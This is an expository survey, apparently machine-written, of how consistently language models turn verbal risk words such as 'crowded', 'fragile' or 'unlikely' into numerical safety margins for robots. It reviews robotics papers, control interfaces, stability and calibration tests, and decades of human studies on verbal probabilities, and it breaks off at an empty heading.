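# How consistently language models turn verbal risk descriptions into numerical safety margins

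## From a risk word to a safety margin

A safety margin is a numerical allowance against harm, such as extra distance from a person, a lower top speed or a lighter grip. People rarely ask for one in numbers. They use risk words such as "crowded", "fragile", "unlikely" or "carefully", which describe how dangerous something is or how careful to be. When a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) relays a person's instructions to a machine, it may have to turn these words into metres, metres per second or newtons. Research on whether models do this consistently draws on psychology, which has studied the numbers people assign to words like "likely" for over half a century, and on robotics, where the numbers control a physical machine.

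Suppose a nurse types a message telling a hospital delivery robot that the corridor to the pharmacy is "crowded". The robot's language model must then set a minimum distance from people and a top speed.

### From word to behaviour

The word "crowded" doesn't specify how many people there are, how wide the corridor is, or whether the people are porters or patients on crutches. The model therefore infers a hazard, perhaps a dozen people, some of them slow and one about to step backwards without looking. From that hazard it outputs numbers, say 0.5 m of clearance and a speed of 0.6 m/s. The robot's planner then turns the numbers into behaviour, and a small difference in the numbers can make a large difference in what the robot does. A robot 0.6 m wide that keeps 0.5 m clear on either side needs a gap of 1.6 m, so it stops and waits if the crowd leaves only 1.5 m. With a clearance of 0.4 m, it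 would need only 1.4 m and would drive through.

Working systems already convert verbal warnings into numerical limits. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) used GPT-4o to turn instructions such as "be extra careful near stairs" into buffer distances and speed limits. A safety filter then enforced these limits by checking the robot's planned motion and changing it when it would break one.

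A clearance that is too small can come from any of the steps before the planner. The model may treat "crowded" as a mild word. It may wrongly infer a crowd of porters who will step aside. Or it may infer the right crowd but choose too small a distance for it. Each of these errors can produce the same 0.3 m clearance, so a test that checks only the number can detect an error but can't show which step caused it.

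### Four kinds of risk word

Verbal probabilities, such as "unlikely" or "almost certain", express a chance on a natural scale with agreed endpoints, 0% and 100%.

Condition adjectives, such as "crowded", "fragile" and "slippery", describe the state of a place or thing. They have no agreed unit. Crowding in a corridor could be measured by people per square metre, the width of the gaps or how often someone has to turn sideways, and none of these is a clearance distance.

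Manner words, such as "carefully" and "gently", describe how to do something without naming the danger. A person who says "carefully" asks directly for a margin, but the model must work out what the margin should protect against.

Degree modifiers such as "slightly" and "drastically" scale another word or an instruction, so they can't be converted to a number without a base value. "Slightly slower", for example, depends on the current speed. Comparative phrases have the same problem. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) point out in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* that "more likely" could describe a change from 10% to 15% or from 40% to 90%.

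Real instructions combine different kinds of risk words. In "Be extra careful near stairs", the degree modifier "extra" modifies the manner word "careful", and in "very unlikely to slip", "very" modifies the verbal probability "unlikely". A test that changes "crowded" to "very crowded" therefore measures two words at once, and its result should not count as evidence about "crowded" alone.

### Likelihood, severity and margin

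Likelihood is the chance that harm happens, severity is how bad the harm would be, and the margin is how the system responds to both. A risk word usually describes only one of the three.

Suppose a nurse says that a bump is "unlikely", meaning an 8% chance per trip at a clearance of 0.2 m, and each further 0.1 m halves the chance and adds one unit of delay. If a bump would only scuff a box, a harm equivalent to 20 units of delay, the first extra 0.1 m would reduce the expected harm by 0.8 units and add 1 unit of delay, so the robot should stay at 0.2 m. If a bump could knock over a patient, a harm equivalent to 300 units, the first four steps would reduce the expected harm by 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 units, and a fifth would reduce it by only 0.75. The best clearance is then 0.6 m, three times as large, although the word and the likelihood are the same in both cases.

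"Fragile" has the opposite gap, since it describes how easily an object breaks but not how hard a gripper must squeeze to lift it. A two-fingered gripper that holds an object by friction needs a force on each finger of at least mg/(2μ), where m is the mass, g is gravitational acceleration and μ is the friction coefficient. With μ at 0.5, a fragile object of 50 g needs about 0.5 N and one of 500 g needs about 4.9 N. *Exp-Force* (2026), which measured the minimum lifting force for 129 objects, accordingly divided its fragile objects into light and heavy at 100 g. "More caution" is also ambiguous for grip, because holding an egg with less force makes it less likely to be crushed but more likely to fall. A test of whether a model becomes more cautious therefore has to specify beforehand which of these harms the model should avoid.

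Institutions can also blur these quantities. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) recalls the alarm in 2015 when the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed processed meat as a Group 1 carcinogen. The label concerned whether processed meat can cause cancer, but many people took it to mean how much it raises the chance. A model would make a similar mistake if it gave "hazardous" a large margin without accounting for how likely or how bad the harm is.

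### Four tests

The translation can be good or bad in four separate ways, each with its own test.

- **Stability:** the same word in the same situation yields nearly the same number across runs and harmless rewordings.
- **Monotonicity:** a stronger risk word never yields less caution than a weaker one, other things equal. For clearance this means a number at least as large, and for speed one no larger.
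- **Calibration to people:** the model's number for a word agrees with the numbers people give it.
- **Calibration to need:** the margin is as large as the actual hazard and the costs of error require.

The first three tests concern the word. Calibration to need concerns the situation, and the word matters there only as evidence about the situation.

An invented example shows how the tests can give different results. The clearance is the gap between a robot and the nearest person ahead, and the test material is a word ladder, here three risk words arranged from mildest to strongest. The robot travels at 0.8 m/s, takes 0.25 s to react and brakes at 1 m/s². Its stopping distance is speed times reaction time, plus speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, which gives 0.20 + 0.32 = 0.52 m.

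| Clearance in metres | "busy" | "crowded" | "packed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, in each of ten runs | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Median answer from people | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Stopping distance at 0.8 m/s | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The model gives the same numbers in all ten runs and keeps the words in order, so it passes monotonicity and at least the repetition half of stability. It fails calibration to people, because its numbers are at most half of theirs, and calibration to need, because the robot could not stop in time at any of the three clearances. People's 0.40 m for "busy" is also too short, so matching their numbers would not guarantee enough room to stop. If the speed is capped at 0.3 m/s, the stopping distance drops to 0.12 m and the model's three clearances become sufficient without changing. A margin therefore has to be judged together with the other margins the system sets.

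A model that answers 0.60 m to every risk word has ignored the word, but its answers are perfectly stable, and they count as monotonic because ties are allowed. Testers should therefore count how many different numbers a ladder produces as well as look for reversals.

Measurements on real models show similar splits, though so far mostly for verbal probabilities. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 expressions. The models kept the expressions in order on average, but rated "possible" at about 51, compared with a human benchmark of about 37. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested nine models on the reverse task, turning numbers into words. When asked to describe how uncertain a prediction was, GPT-5.4 chose the same phrase every time for the same input, but scored only 0.37 out of 1 on a measure the researchers call calibration. This measure is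 mainly based on how often a model's words contradict the order of the numbers, with a deduction for phrases the model never uses. In the terms above, it is therefore closer to monotonicity than to either kind of calibration.

### Temperature and sampling

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that at each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software converts the scores into probabilities, and a decoder may then draw the next token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides each score by the temperature before the conversion, so lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely. Suppose the model has written "0." and the next token is either "5", with a score of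 2, or "8", with a score of 1. The decoder picks "5" 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero, it takes the token with the highest score. At temperature 1, the robot would get 0.8 m of clearance instead of 0.5 m on roughly one trip in four, even though the corridor and the request were the same.

This variation can persist even at temperature zero, which should remove it "at least theoretically" (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025). Servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computer arithmetic rounds, a different order can change the last digits of a token's score, which is enough to swap two nearly tied tokens (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). Numeric actions are also affected. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026)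 ran each of ten degree modifiers 30 times through Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature zero, and four produced more than one value.

Testers cannot set the temperature to zero on some leading models. GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), and Anthropic instructs developers to omit the setting on Claude Fable 5.2. To test the stability of such a model, testers have to repeat the same request many times and report the spread of the answers. This is also closer to the conditions a robot would encounter in service.

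### How much direct evidence exists

The obvious experiment would ask several models for clearances or speed limits under conditions described by a graded series of adjectives, say from "quiet" to "packed". Seven searches of the preprint server arXiv found no such study as of early December 2026, though they could have missed one published only elsewhere.

In the closest work, Tabach had Claude Haiku 4.5 act on sentences of the form "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation", using ten modifiers from "slightly" to "drastically", and recorded the share of time the model set. At temperature zero, the modifiers produced five distinct median values, with "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all at 50%. The study tests how graded words translate into a numerical action, but it covers one model and one kind of word, involves no danger, and has no human baseline to show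 whether people would also treat those four words alike.

*Logic-Guided Socially-aware Robot Navigation World Model* (2025) comes close to testing "crowded". It reports that directly prompted models, including GPT-5, complete fewer navigation tasks as crowds thicken. But the study varied the crowd and counted successes, so it doesn't show what number any of the models would attach to the word. For "fragile", *DeliGrasp* (2024) used a language model to turn object descriptions into grasp policies, which applies the translation but isn't a ladder test of it.

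Most of the evidence therefore concerns verbal probabilities. Petridis and colleagues cover 19 models, and *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) compares models with human values pooled from older studies. Some related work suggests that the gap between ordering items and placing them on a scale is not limited to probability. In *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), reasoning models ordered words such as "many" and "most" roughly as people do, but often used them over much wider or much narrower ranges. In *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026), models ordered political parties correctly at more than twice the baseline rate, but placed them on a scale less accurately than a rule that always gives the same answer.

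Verbal probabilities and degree modifiers are useful substitutes because they also require turning a word without a unit into a number. Verbal probabilities can be compared with decades of human answers, and Tabach's degree modifiers had to be turned into an action, not just an estimate. Both are still only partial substitutes. A probability scale has fixed ends, which a prompt can state, as Petridis and colleagues' prompt did. Clearance in metres has no fixed upper end, and the right value depends on the robot, the corridor and the people in it, so "crowded" is probably the harder word. If so, a model's errors on "unlikely" are good reason to doubt its number for "crowded", but accuracy on "unlikely" is only weak reason to trust that number.

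The results may also depend on which models were tested. The newest models Petridis and colleagues tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, while Tabach used a small model and Feng and colleagues relied on GPT-4o. Stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2, have come out since. They may make fewer of these errors, but confirming that would require testing them on the same ladders.

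## How existing systems let a model set the margin

Systems that already act on verbal warnings differ mainly in how much control the language model has over the safety margin. Some let the model set a distance in metres, while others ask it only for a label or score that engineers have already matched to a distance or speed. This design choice determines where errors can occur and how large they can be.

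Most of these systems place the language model above a conventional controller. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the model sets a few parameters every few seconds or minutes and a fast controller uses them to steer the machine until the next update. They treat each parameter as an ideal value plus an error. If the controller's command changes by at most L for each unit of change in the parameter, an error of size e changes the command by at most L × e. That bound helps engineers argue that the machine stays stable, but a stable robot can still keep a safety margin that is too small.

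The model and the controller can meet in four ways.

| Interface | What the model outputs | Who chooses the number | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in numbers | A distance and speed limits | The model | A wrong number of almost any size |
| Choosing a category | A label such as "caution" | Engineers, once for each label | A wrong label, or too few labels |
| Adjusting controller settings | Importance ratings, a target speed, a safe distance | The model and engineers together | The right direction but the wrong amount |
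| Rating danger | A score for each obstacle | The model sets the score, engineers set its effect | A poor score, or a good score with the wrong effect on the path |

### Filling in numbers

Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o turn "be extra careful near stairs" into limits by filling in all five fields of a template: the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance, a top speed and a top turning speed. The model therefore chooses all the numbers. A camera system then locates the stairs, and the safety filter enforces the limits around them.

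For a vague instruction like this one, the filter treats the robot as unsafe only when it is both inside the buffer and over a speed limit. If the model sets the buffer to 0.5 m and the limit to 0.3 m/s, the robot may pass the stairs at 1 m/s from 0.6 m away, or come closer if it first slows to below 0.3 m/s. Someone who says "extra careful" might want both the distance and the low speed, but the engineers' rule requires only one. (The printed formula also subtracts the buffer from the speed terms, which looks like a mistake because it mixes metres with metres per second.)

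To enforce the limits, the filter simulates 50 possible sequences of commands at a time and looks for the one whose most dangerous moment is the least dangerous. The simpler version of the filter lets the planner's command through if the predicted margin stays above 0.25 m, the radius of the robot's base. Otherwise it substitutes the safest sequence it has found. The filter does not correct errors in the model's number. If the model writes 0.05 m for the stairs, the filter enforces 0.05 m. Errors can also occur earlier, if the model names the wrong object, or later, if the camera system marks the wrong area.

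Feng and colleagues tested the stairs instruction and "Fruits can fall from the trees" five times each in simulation. The robot respected the constraints in all ten runs but reached its goal in only six. Two runs timed out because the camera system marked too large an area as forbidden, and two because the filter kept overriding the planner. An oversized buffer could contribute to either kind of timeout, but these figures don't show how large the buffers were.

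A newer design, from the 2026 paper *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, removes the template and feeds a numerical representation of the instruction directly into a learned filter. One filter can then handle many instructions without retraining, but engineers can no longer check an explicit buffer in metres.

### Choosing a category

In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ask GPT-4o for a label instead of a number. For each object near a robot arm, GPT-4o receives a description of the scene and the name of whatever the arm is holding, and it answers "caution" or "no caution". For example, a cup of water near a laptop calls for "caution". The model produces the risk word instead of receiving one, and the engineers have already decided what it means.

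They attach the meaning through a control barrier function, written h, which measures how far the arm is from an unsafe region. It is positive at a safe distance and zero at the edge. The safety filter requires that

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α is a function that the engineers choose. In plain terms, the arm may use up its remaining margin only at a limited rate, and that rate falls to zero at the edge. The closer the arm gets, the more slowly it must approach.

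In their demonstration, Brunke and colleagues limited how fast h could shrink to α(h) = h² per second for ordinary motion and α(h) = ¼h² for "caution". An arm that always approaches at the fastest permitted rate takes one second to go from h = 1 to h = 0.5 in ordinary motion, and four seconds under "caution". The edge stays in the same place, so "caution" slows the approach but adds no final clearance, which would disappoint a user who meant "keep further away".

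With these two settings, a wrong label can only make the permitted approach four times too fast or four times too slow. But two labels can't distinguish "slightly careful" from "extremely careful". Brunke and colleagues also checked GPT-4o's answers against a reference set of more than 50 constraints. When they asked for one constraint at a time, the model found 99% of those in the set, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct, so it erred mostly towards needless caution. When they asked for all the constraints at once, the figures fell to 78% and 29%. The set mixes speed labels with rules about position and rotation, so these figures don't measure the accuracy of the "caution" labels separately. The researchers also adjusted the final prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on their validation data, so the results may overstate the model's accuracy.

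Other systems offer more than two choices. In *See Something, Say Something* (2026), a model scores a hazard from 0 to 10, and the software converts 0–4 to low, 5–7 to medium and 8–10 to high. The category determines how a robot words a warning, not how far it stays from the hazard. Repeated runs on the same input gave the same category, but the scores may still have varied, since a score can move between 5 and 7 without changing the category. The scale is supposed to be continuous, but the printed bands don't assign a category to a score of 4.5.

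*Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) has a language model choose values for a driving controller. The model must estimate road friction as 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 and its uncertainty about that estimate as 0.05 or 0.3. If the user says "maybe" or "probably", the prompt tells the model to pick the most likely road type that the user named. "Maybe icy" and "probably icy" should therefore both give a friction of 0.3, so the model can distinguish them only by choosing between the two uncertainty values.

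### Adjusting controller settings

A person can also ask for a change in behaviour, as in "take more distance to humans". The mobile robot in *Hey Robot! Personalizing Robot Navigation through Model Predictive Control* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, 2024) accepts such requests. Its controller repeatedly plans a short stretch of motion and picks the plan with the lowest total penalty. The total is a weighted sum of penalties for behaviour such as straying from the path, missing the target speed and accelerating hard.

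The researchers considered language models unreliable at tuning weights, so they had GPT-4o-mini rate the importance of each term from 0 to 10. The software divides each rating by the average rating to get the term's weight. For settings with a physical meaning, such as the target speed and the safe distance, the model writes the number directly.

Dividing by the average can cancel the effect of a higher rating. Suppose five terms all start with a rating of 5, so each has a weight of 1. If the model responds to "be smoother" by raising the two smoothness terms to 7 and the two path-following terms to 9, the average rises to 7.4 and the smoothness weights fall to about 0.95. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues tried "be smoother" ten times, and it failed twice, both times because of this kind of error.

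The instruction "Take more distance to humans" succeeded in all ten attempts, but success meant only that the settings moved in the right direction. Raising the safe distance from 1 m to either 1.05 m or 3 m would have counted.

The researchers also ran the complete system in a simulated corridor, ten times for each instruction. The robot had to follow a path through the corridor in every run, and most runs added another instruction.

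| Added instruction | Average speed (m/s) | Minimum distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 0.22 |
| "Drive carefully" | 1.38 | 0.15 |
| Told that it is in a hospital | 1.41 | 0.25 |
| Told that it is in a factory without humans | 2.55 | 0.33 |
| Told to keep at least 1.5 m from pedestrians | 1.74 | 1.16 |

The instruction "Drive carefully" cut the robot's speed by 45%, but the robot came closer to pedestrians than it did without the instruction. This is probably because the path-following objective has no term for distance from people. A separate rule prevents collisions, but the model had no setting for increasing the clearance beyond that. It could adjust only the speed, the smoothness and how closely the robot followed its path. The fault probably lies in these settings, although a distance test would make the model seem to have misunderstood "carefully".

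The user stated the distance in the 1.5 m instruction, so the model had no vague word to interpret, yet the robot came within 1.16 m on average. This error entered after the number was set. The controller may have traded distance against its other objectives, or the fault may lie in the cost code, which the model writes itself for new kinds of request. The paper's example of this code compares the square of the distance with the safe distance, not its square. With a setting of 1.5, this would put the boundary at √1.5, or about 1.22 m, close to the measured value. But the example may contain a misprint, because it also applies the penalty on the wrong side of the boundary.

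Errors can also arise when a number could be either a change or a target. *LLM Granularity for On-the-Fly Robot Control* (Wang, Robbiani and Guo, 2024) reports a small early test in which Llama 3 70B responded to the command "move the arm up" by setting every joint angle of a robot arm to zero. The paper describes the result as a small, cautious movement, but its log shows that one joint turned by about 1.09 radians (62 degrees), because the zeros were target positions, not amounts of movement. A system can make the same mistake with "slightly more distance" if the model writes 0.2 m as an increase and the controller reads it as the new total.

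Driving systems use the same interface. In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models*, Baumann, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a model change the cost weights, speed limits and wall margin of a one-tenth-scale car. They tested the instruction "Drive as far away from the walls as possible!" by measuring the car's typical distance from the centreline in simulation. GPT-4o reduced that distance by 19% compared with the default settings. Without extra hints in the prompt, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B increased it by 15%, and Phi-3-mini didn't complete the run. With hints, the two smaller models reduced it by 9% and 7%.

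The instruction to stay "as far as possible" is easier than most because it has a correct answer, the middle of the track. "Drive normally" is less specific, so Baumann and colleagues supplied hints about normal speeds and safe distances. An engineer who puts those ranges in the prompt has already done much of the translation from words to numbers.

*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a check by the user. Its model adjusts the cost weights and target speed, then describes the change in words for the user to approve. The user could catch a change in the wrong direction but would be less likely to catch one of the wrong size, because "a larger gap to the car ahead" could mean 1 m more or 10 m more.

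### Rating danger

In the fourth interface, the model judges how dangerous each obstacle is, and a path planner works out the clearance. *Bootstrapped LLM Semantics for Context-Aware Path Planning* (Amani, Behesthi and Akhavian, 2025) tested this mainly on simulated construction sites. The system turns a sentence into a path in four steps.

1. **Ratings.** GPT-4o-mini reads a sentence about the site and rates the danger of each type of obstacle from 0 to 1. The software repeats the request 16 times at temperature 1, so the ratings can differ.
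2. **Bayesian bootstrap.** The 16 ratings are only a sample of what the model might have answered. To represent this uncertainty, the software gives the ratings random weights that add up to 1, and it repeats this 3,000 times. Each set of weights is one plausible picture of how the model's answers are spread.
3. **Tail average.** The software discards the lowest part of the spread and averages the rest, which leaves a single danger rating, r, for each obstacle.
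4. **Path cost.** The planner searches for the path with the lowest total cost. Each step costs its own length plus a penalty for nearby obstacles:

   cost of a step = length + γ × (sum over obstacles of λ × r × e^(−d))

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, λ is the basic strength of its penalty, and γ sets the weight of danger relative to length. The model supplies only r, and the engineers choose λ and γ. The clearance depends on the ratings, these constants and the site layout, so nobody chooses it directly.

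Amani and colleagues compared three descriptions of the same work zone. In one it was "very busy", in another it was "very empty", and in the third every station was very busy except the forklift, which was "off schedule". The paper gives no unit for the distances.

| | "Very busy" | "Very empty" | Busy except forklift | Plain shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation rating | 0.600 | 0.259 | 0.776 | – |
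| Crane rating | 0.720 | 0.365 | 0.626 | – |
| Barrier rating | 0.437 | 0.332 | 0.440 | – |
| Forklift rating | 0.741 | 0.376 | 0.177 | – |
| Path length | 88.14 | 71.01 | 73.36 | 65.25 |
| Minimum clearance | 7.50 | 4.30 | 1.58 | 0.50 |

All four ratings and the clearance are higher for "very busy" than for "very empty", as monotonicity requires. The barrier's rating changes least, which makes sense because a barrier doesn't become much more dangerous when people are working. But the test uses only two opposite descriptions, so it can't show whether "fairly busy" would fall between them.

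The forklift's rating nearly doubles, from 0.376 to 0.741. Under the penalty formula, 0.68 units of extra distance would cancel that increase, since ln(0.741/0.376) is about 0.68. But the minimum clearance rose by 3.20 units and the path grew by 17 units, probably because the planner switched to a different route. A small rating error near such a switching point could therefore have a large effect, and the simple L × e bound would not hold for the choice of path.

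The crane's rating falls from 0.720 to 0.626 between two descriptions that both imply a busy crane, which raises a question about how stable the ratings are. The workstation's rating rises from 0.600 to 0.776. The word "station" in the last description may have drawn attention to the workstation, or the quiet forklift may have changed how the model rated everything else. The crane's drop could also be due to chance. A gap of 0.094 between two averages of 16 ratings would be unlikely to arise by chance if single ratings typically varied by 0.1, but not if they varied by 0.2. Amani and colleagues don't report how much single ratings varied for these descriptions, so the cause remains unclear.

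The tail average adds little caution because the researchers set it to 0.1, which under their definition discards only the lowest tenth of the distribution. With 16 different ratings of equal weight, this removes just the lowest one. If the ratings ran evenly from 0.50 to 0.80, their ordinary mean would be 0.65 and the tail average would be 0.66. A setting of 0.9 would give 0.79. The ratings in the table are therefore close to ordinary means. Under some other definitions of this statistic, 0.1 would mean averaging only the most dangerous tenth, which would be far more cautious, but Amani and colleagues state that values near zero approach the mean.

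They also tested descriptions that contain no risk word. When the prompt said that the plumbing team had "just started work", the pipe storage area received a rating of 0.528, and the robot kept at least 5.70 units clear of obstacles. When the team had finished and left, the rating fell to 0.237. The path then had the same length (53.66) and minimum clearance (0.50) as the plain shortest path. Its average clearance was slightly lower (9.16 versus 9.44), so the robot took a different route that was no more cautious.

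All three storage areas still had danger ratings between 0.237 and 0.312 after the team left, but these ratings did not increase the minimum clearance. In the "very empty" work zone, ratings between 0.259 and 0.376 raised the minimum clearance from 0.50 to 4.30. The layouts differed, and the researchers set γ to 1.5 in the work zone and 1.0 on the plumbing site. A rating of about 0.3 can therefore lead to a large margin in one place and none in another. Testers would need to check the rating as well as the path to judge how the model translates descriptions into numbers.

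Repeating the question 16 times can reduce random variation in the answers, but it can't correct ratings that are all too low. *Digital Twin-Guided Robot Path Planning* (2025) also used a model, GPT-3.5-Turbo at temperature 1, to give each obstacle a danger score.

*Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne et al., 2025) instead takes the distances from human behaviour. ChatGPT 5 rated about 60,000 pairs of household objects from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe). A separate model learned from seven videos how far a person keeps one object from another. For a given distance, the system multiplies the probability that the pair is safe, which comes from the rating, by the share of human distances shorter than that distance. The buffer is the distance at which this product reaches 0.1.

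Leaving aside a further correction for distance, the buffer is set so that the probability multiplied by the share of human distances below the buffer equals 0.1. If the probability is 0.5, the buffer is the distance that 20% of the human distances fall below. If the probability drops to 0.25, the buffer grows to the distance that 40% fall below. The language model therefore determines which point on the human scale is used and does not have to generate a distance itself.

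### What the evaluations measure

These papers mostly evaluate whole systems, reporting whether the robot reached its goal, broke a constraint or kept a larger clearance. A system can do very well on these measures even when the model's original number is poor. With the full filter, Brunke and colleagues' robot arm committed no violations in 40 teleoperated movements, but GPT-4o had generated the constraints, and the result doesn't show whether they were right. The researchers also set the level of caution by hand when they compared approach speeds.

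None of the papers gives a model risk words of increasing severity in a fixed situation and compares its number for each word with an independent standard. Several do test part of the translation from words to numbers separately from the robot's movement. The models they use range from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini to ChatGPT 5, and stronger ones have come out since.

Feng and colleagues gave GPT-4o 12 instructions five times each. They judged 52 of the 60 answers correct, and in the other eight cases the model asked for clarification. They could check "maintain 0.25 m margin from cars" against the stated number. But for "be extra careful near stairs", they gave no standard for the correct buffer and did not report how much it varied over the five attempts.

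Chen and colleagues compared models with people on rankings instead of distances. They asked 17 participants to rank videos of a cup approaching different places by risk, then had ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 3 pick the safest and riskiest from still images. The models' answers changed between attempts. On a set of shelves, the faster version of ChatGPT 5 matched people's choice of the safest in four of five attempts, but their choice of the riskiest in only one. The models saw only the first and last frames of each video, so missing information may explain some of the disagreement.

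The clearest measurement of the language step concerns an area instead of a margin. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) used OWLv2, a model that finds objects in images from a verbal description, to mark places a robot should avoid, and compared the marked area with the true one. In a home gym, the marked area was 0.83 times the correct size for "floormat and weights" but 4.04 times for the vaguer "exercise station". In a hallway, four names for a rug all gave areas close to the correct size.

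## What people do with the same words

The natural standard for the number a model assigns to a risk word is the number people would assign. Researchers have collected such numbers since the 1960s, mostly for verbal probabilities, but people's answers differ so much that the standard itself needs examining. The answers also differ in regular ways. Models trained on human writing may show the same patterns, so each pattern is something to test for in models.

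### "Serious possibility"

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65%, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), but the official and his colleagues had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

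A survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers found much more agreement on the meaning of some phrases than others. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, counted a consensus when at least 70% of people answered within 10 points of the most common answer. "Probably" easily met that threshold, with 90% of analysts within 10 points of 75%. "Serious possibility" fell short because only 49% of analysts came within 10 points of 60%, and their answers had two peaks.

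A model could convert a nurse's "serious possibility" to 60% on every run and pass a stability test, but if the nurse meant 20%, the model's estimate would be 40 percentage points too high.

### Typical values and the split over "possible"

Group averages are much steadier than individual answers. In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, Mosteller and Youtz (1990) collected averages for 52 expressions from 20 studies, whose participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies. "Always" averaged 98%, "certain" 95%, and "impossible" and "never" 1% each.

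Adam Kucharski collected a much larger set of answers through an online quiz, which he described in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. The figures below cover 5,174 people and come from the summary by Thimons (2026) in *Tidy Tuesday*. The last column leaves out the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of the answers.

| Phrase | Mean (%) | Median (%) | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
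| Highly unlikely | 9.2 | 5 | 1–20 |
| Unlikely | 19.0 | 20 | 5–30 |
| Might happen | 40.0 | 40 | 15–60 |
| About even | 50.0 | 50 | 50–50 |
| Realistic possibility | 57.0 | 60 | 25–80 |
| Likely | 72.6 | 75 | 60–85 |
| Highly likely | 85.3 | 90 | 75–95 |
| Almost certain | 94.0 | 95 | 90–99 |

Mosteller and Youtz also proposed that adding "very", or a negation such as "un-", produces a phrase half as far from the nearest end of the scale as the original phrase was from its own nearest end. The quiz data allow a rough check, with "highly" in place of "very". People put "likely" 27.4 points below 100%, so the rule predicts 86.3% for "highly likely", and people gave 85.3%. They gave "unlikely" 19%, so the rule predicts 9.5% for "highly unlikely", and they gave 9.2%. The rule is less accurate for the negation, predicting 13.7% for "unlikely" instead of 19%.

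A model that follows human usage should therefore roughly halve the chance when "unlikely" becomes "very unlikely". In the hospital example, each extra 0.1 m of clearance halves the chance of a bump, so adding "very" should reduce the clearance by about 0.1 m. A reduction of 0.4 m is far too large.

The exception in Mosteller and Youtz's collection was "possible", which meant distinctly different things to different people. Kent had described two of its meanings. In the strict sense, "possible" covers everything between impossibility and certainty and gives no odds. In everyday speech it often means a low chance, below 40%, 30% or 20%. Analysts in Wark's survey most often put "possibly" at 50%, but Wark recorded a range as its midpoint, so an analyst who marked everything from 10% to 90% also counted as 50%.

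The two senses of "possible" complicate one of the clearest errors measured in models so far, the high average rating the word received from the 19 models Petridis and colleagues tested. Stronger models have come out since. A rating near 50 could be a poor reading of the everyday sense or a reasonable midpoint for the strict one. A tester can't tell which from the number alone, so "possible" is a bad word to use on a ladder.

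### Order and values

People agree more on the order of probability phrases than on their numerical values. In *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, Kong, Barnett and Mosteller asked physicians, medical students and other professionals to assign percentages to 12 expressions. Seven had also appeared in an earlier study by other researchers, and their average values fell in the same order in both studies, but the values themselves differed.

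People rank phrases consistently only when their meanings are far apart. Kucharski asked people which of two phrases meant the higher chance. Nobody put "almost no chance" above "will happen", but people split almost evenly between "could happen" and "might happen". The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that in some studies of the climate panel's vocabulary, people ranked terms in the reverse of the intended order.

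Monotonicity is probably easier for a model than calibration to people, so passing a monotonicity test is weak evidence of calibration. In such a test, giving "unlikely" more clearance than "likely" is a failure, but giving "might bump someone" a little more than "could bump someone" is not, because people don't order those phrases either.

Rounding leads people to give different words the same number. More than half of the quiz answers were multiples of 10, almost a third ended in 5, and one person in five rounded every answer. If a model rounds in the same way, it may give 0.5 m to several neighbouring words and jump to 1 m for the next. The margins would still be in the right order, but most neighbouring words would have the same one.

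### One person and a group

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several literature reviews which conclude that each person uses these words consistently, but that people differ from one another. One person may always use "likely" for at least 50%, and another for at least 75%. Training in probability doesn't seem to remove the differences. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) compared statisticians with other people and found that the spread of answers was very similar in both groups.

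On average, one person uses a phrase more consistently than a group does, but this isn't a safe assumption for any particular phrase. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes an experiment in which 20 people chose their own words for the chances shown on 11 spinners (wheels divided into coloured sectors). They produced 111 different phrases, and the researchers measured how much the spinners varied for each one. In about half the cases, one person's use of a phrase varied more than its use varied between people.

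A single model is more like one speaker than a crowd. If ten runs agree, that model is consistent, but another may interpret the same words differently, so engineers who replace the model in a robot would need to measure again what margin it assigns to each risk description. The robot also takes instructions from many nurses, so even a model that matched the average nurse exactly would set margins that are too small for some of them and too large for others.

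### Negative wording

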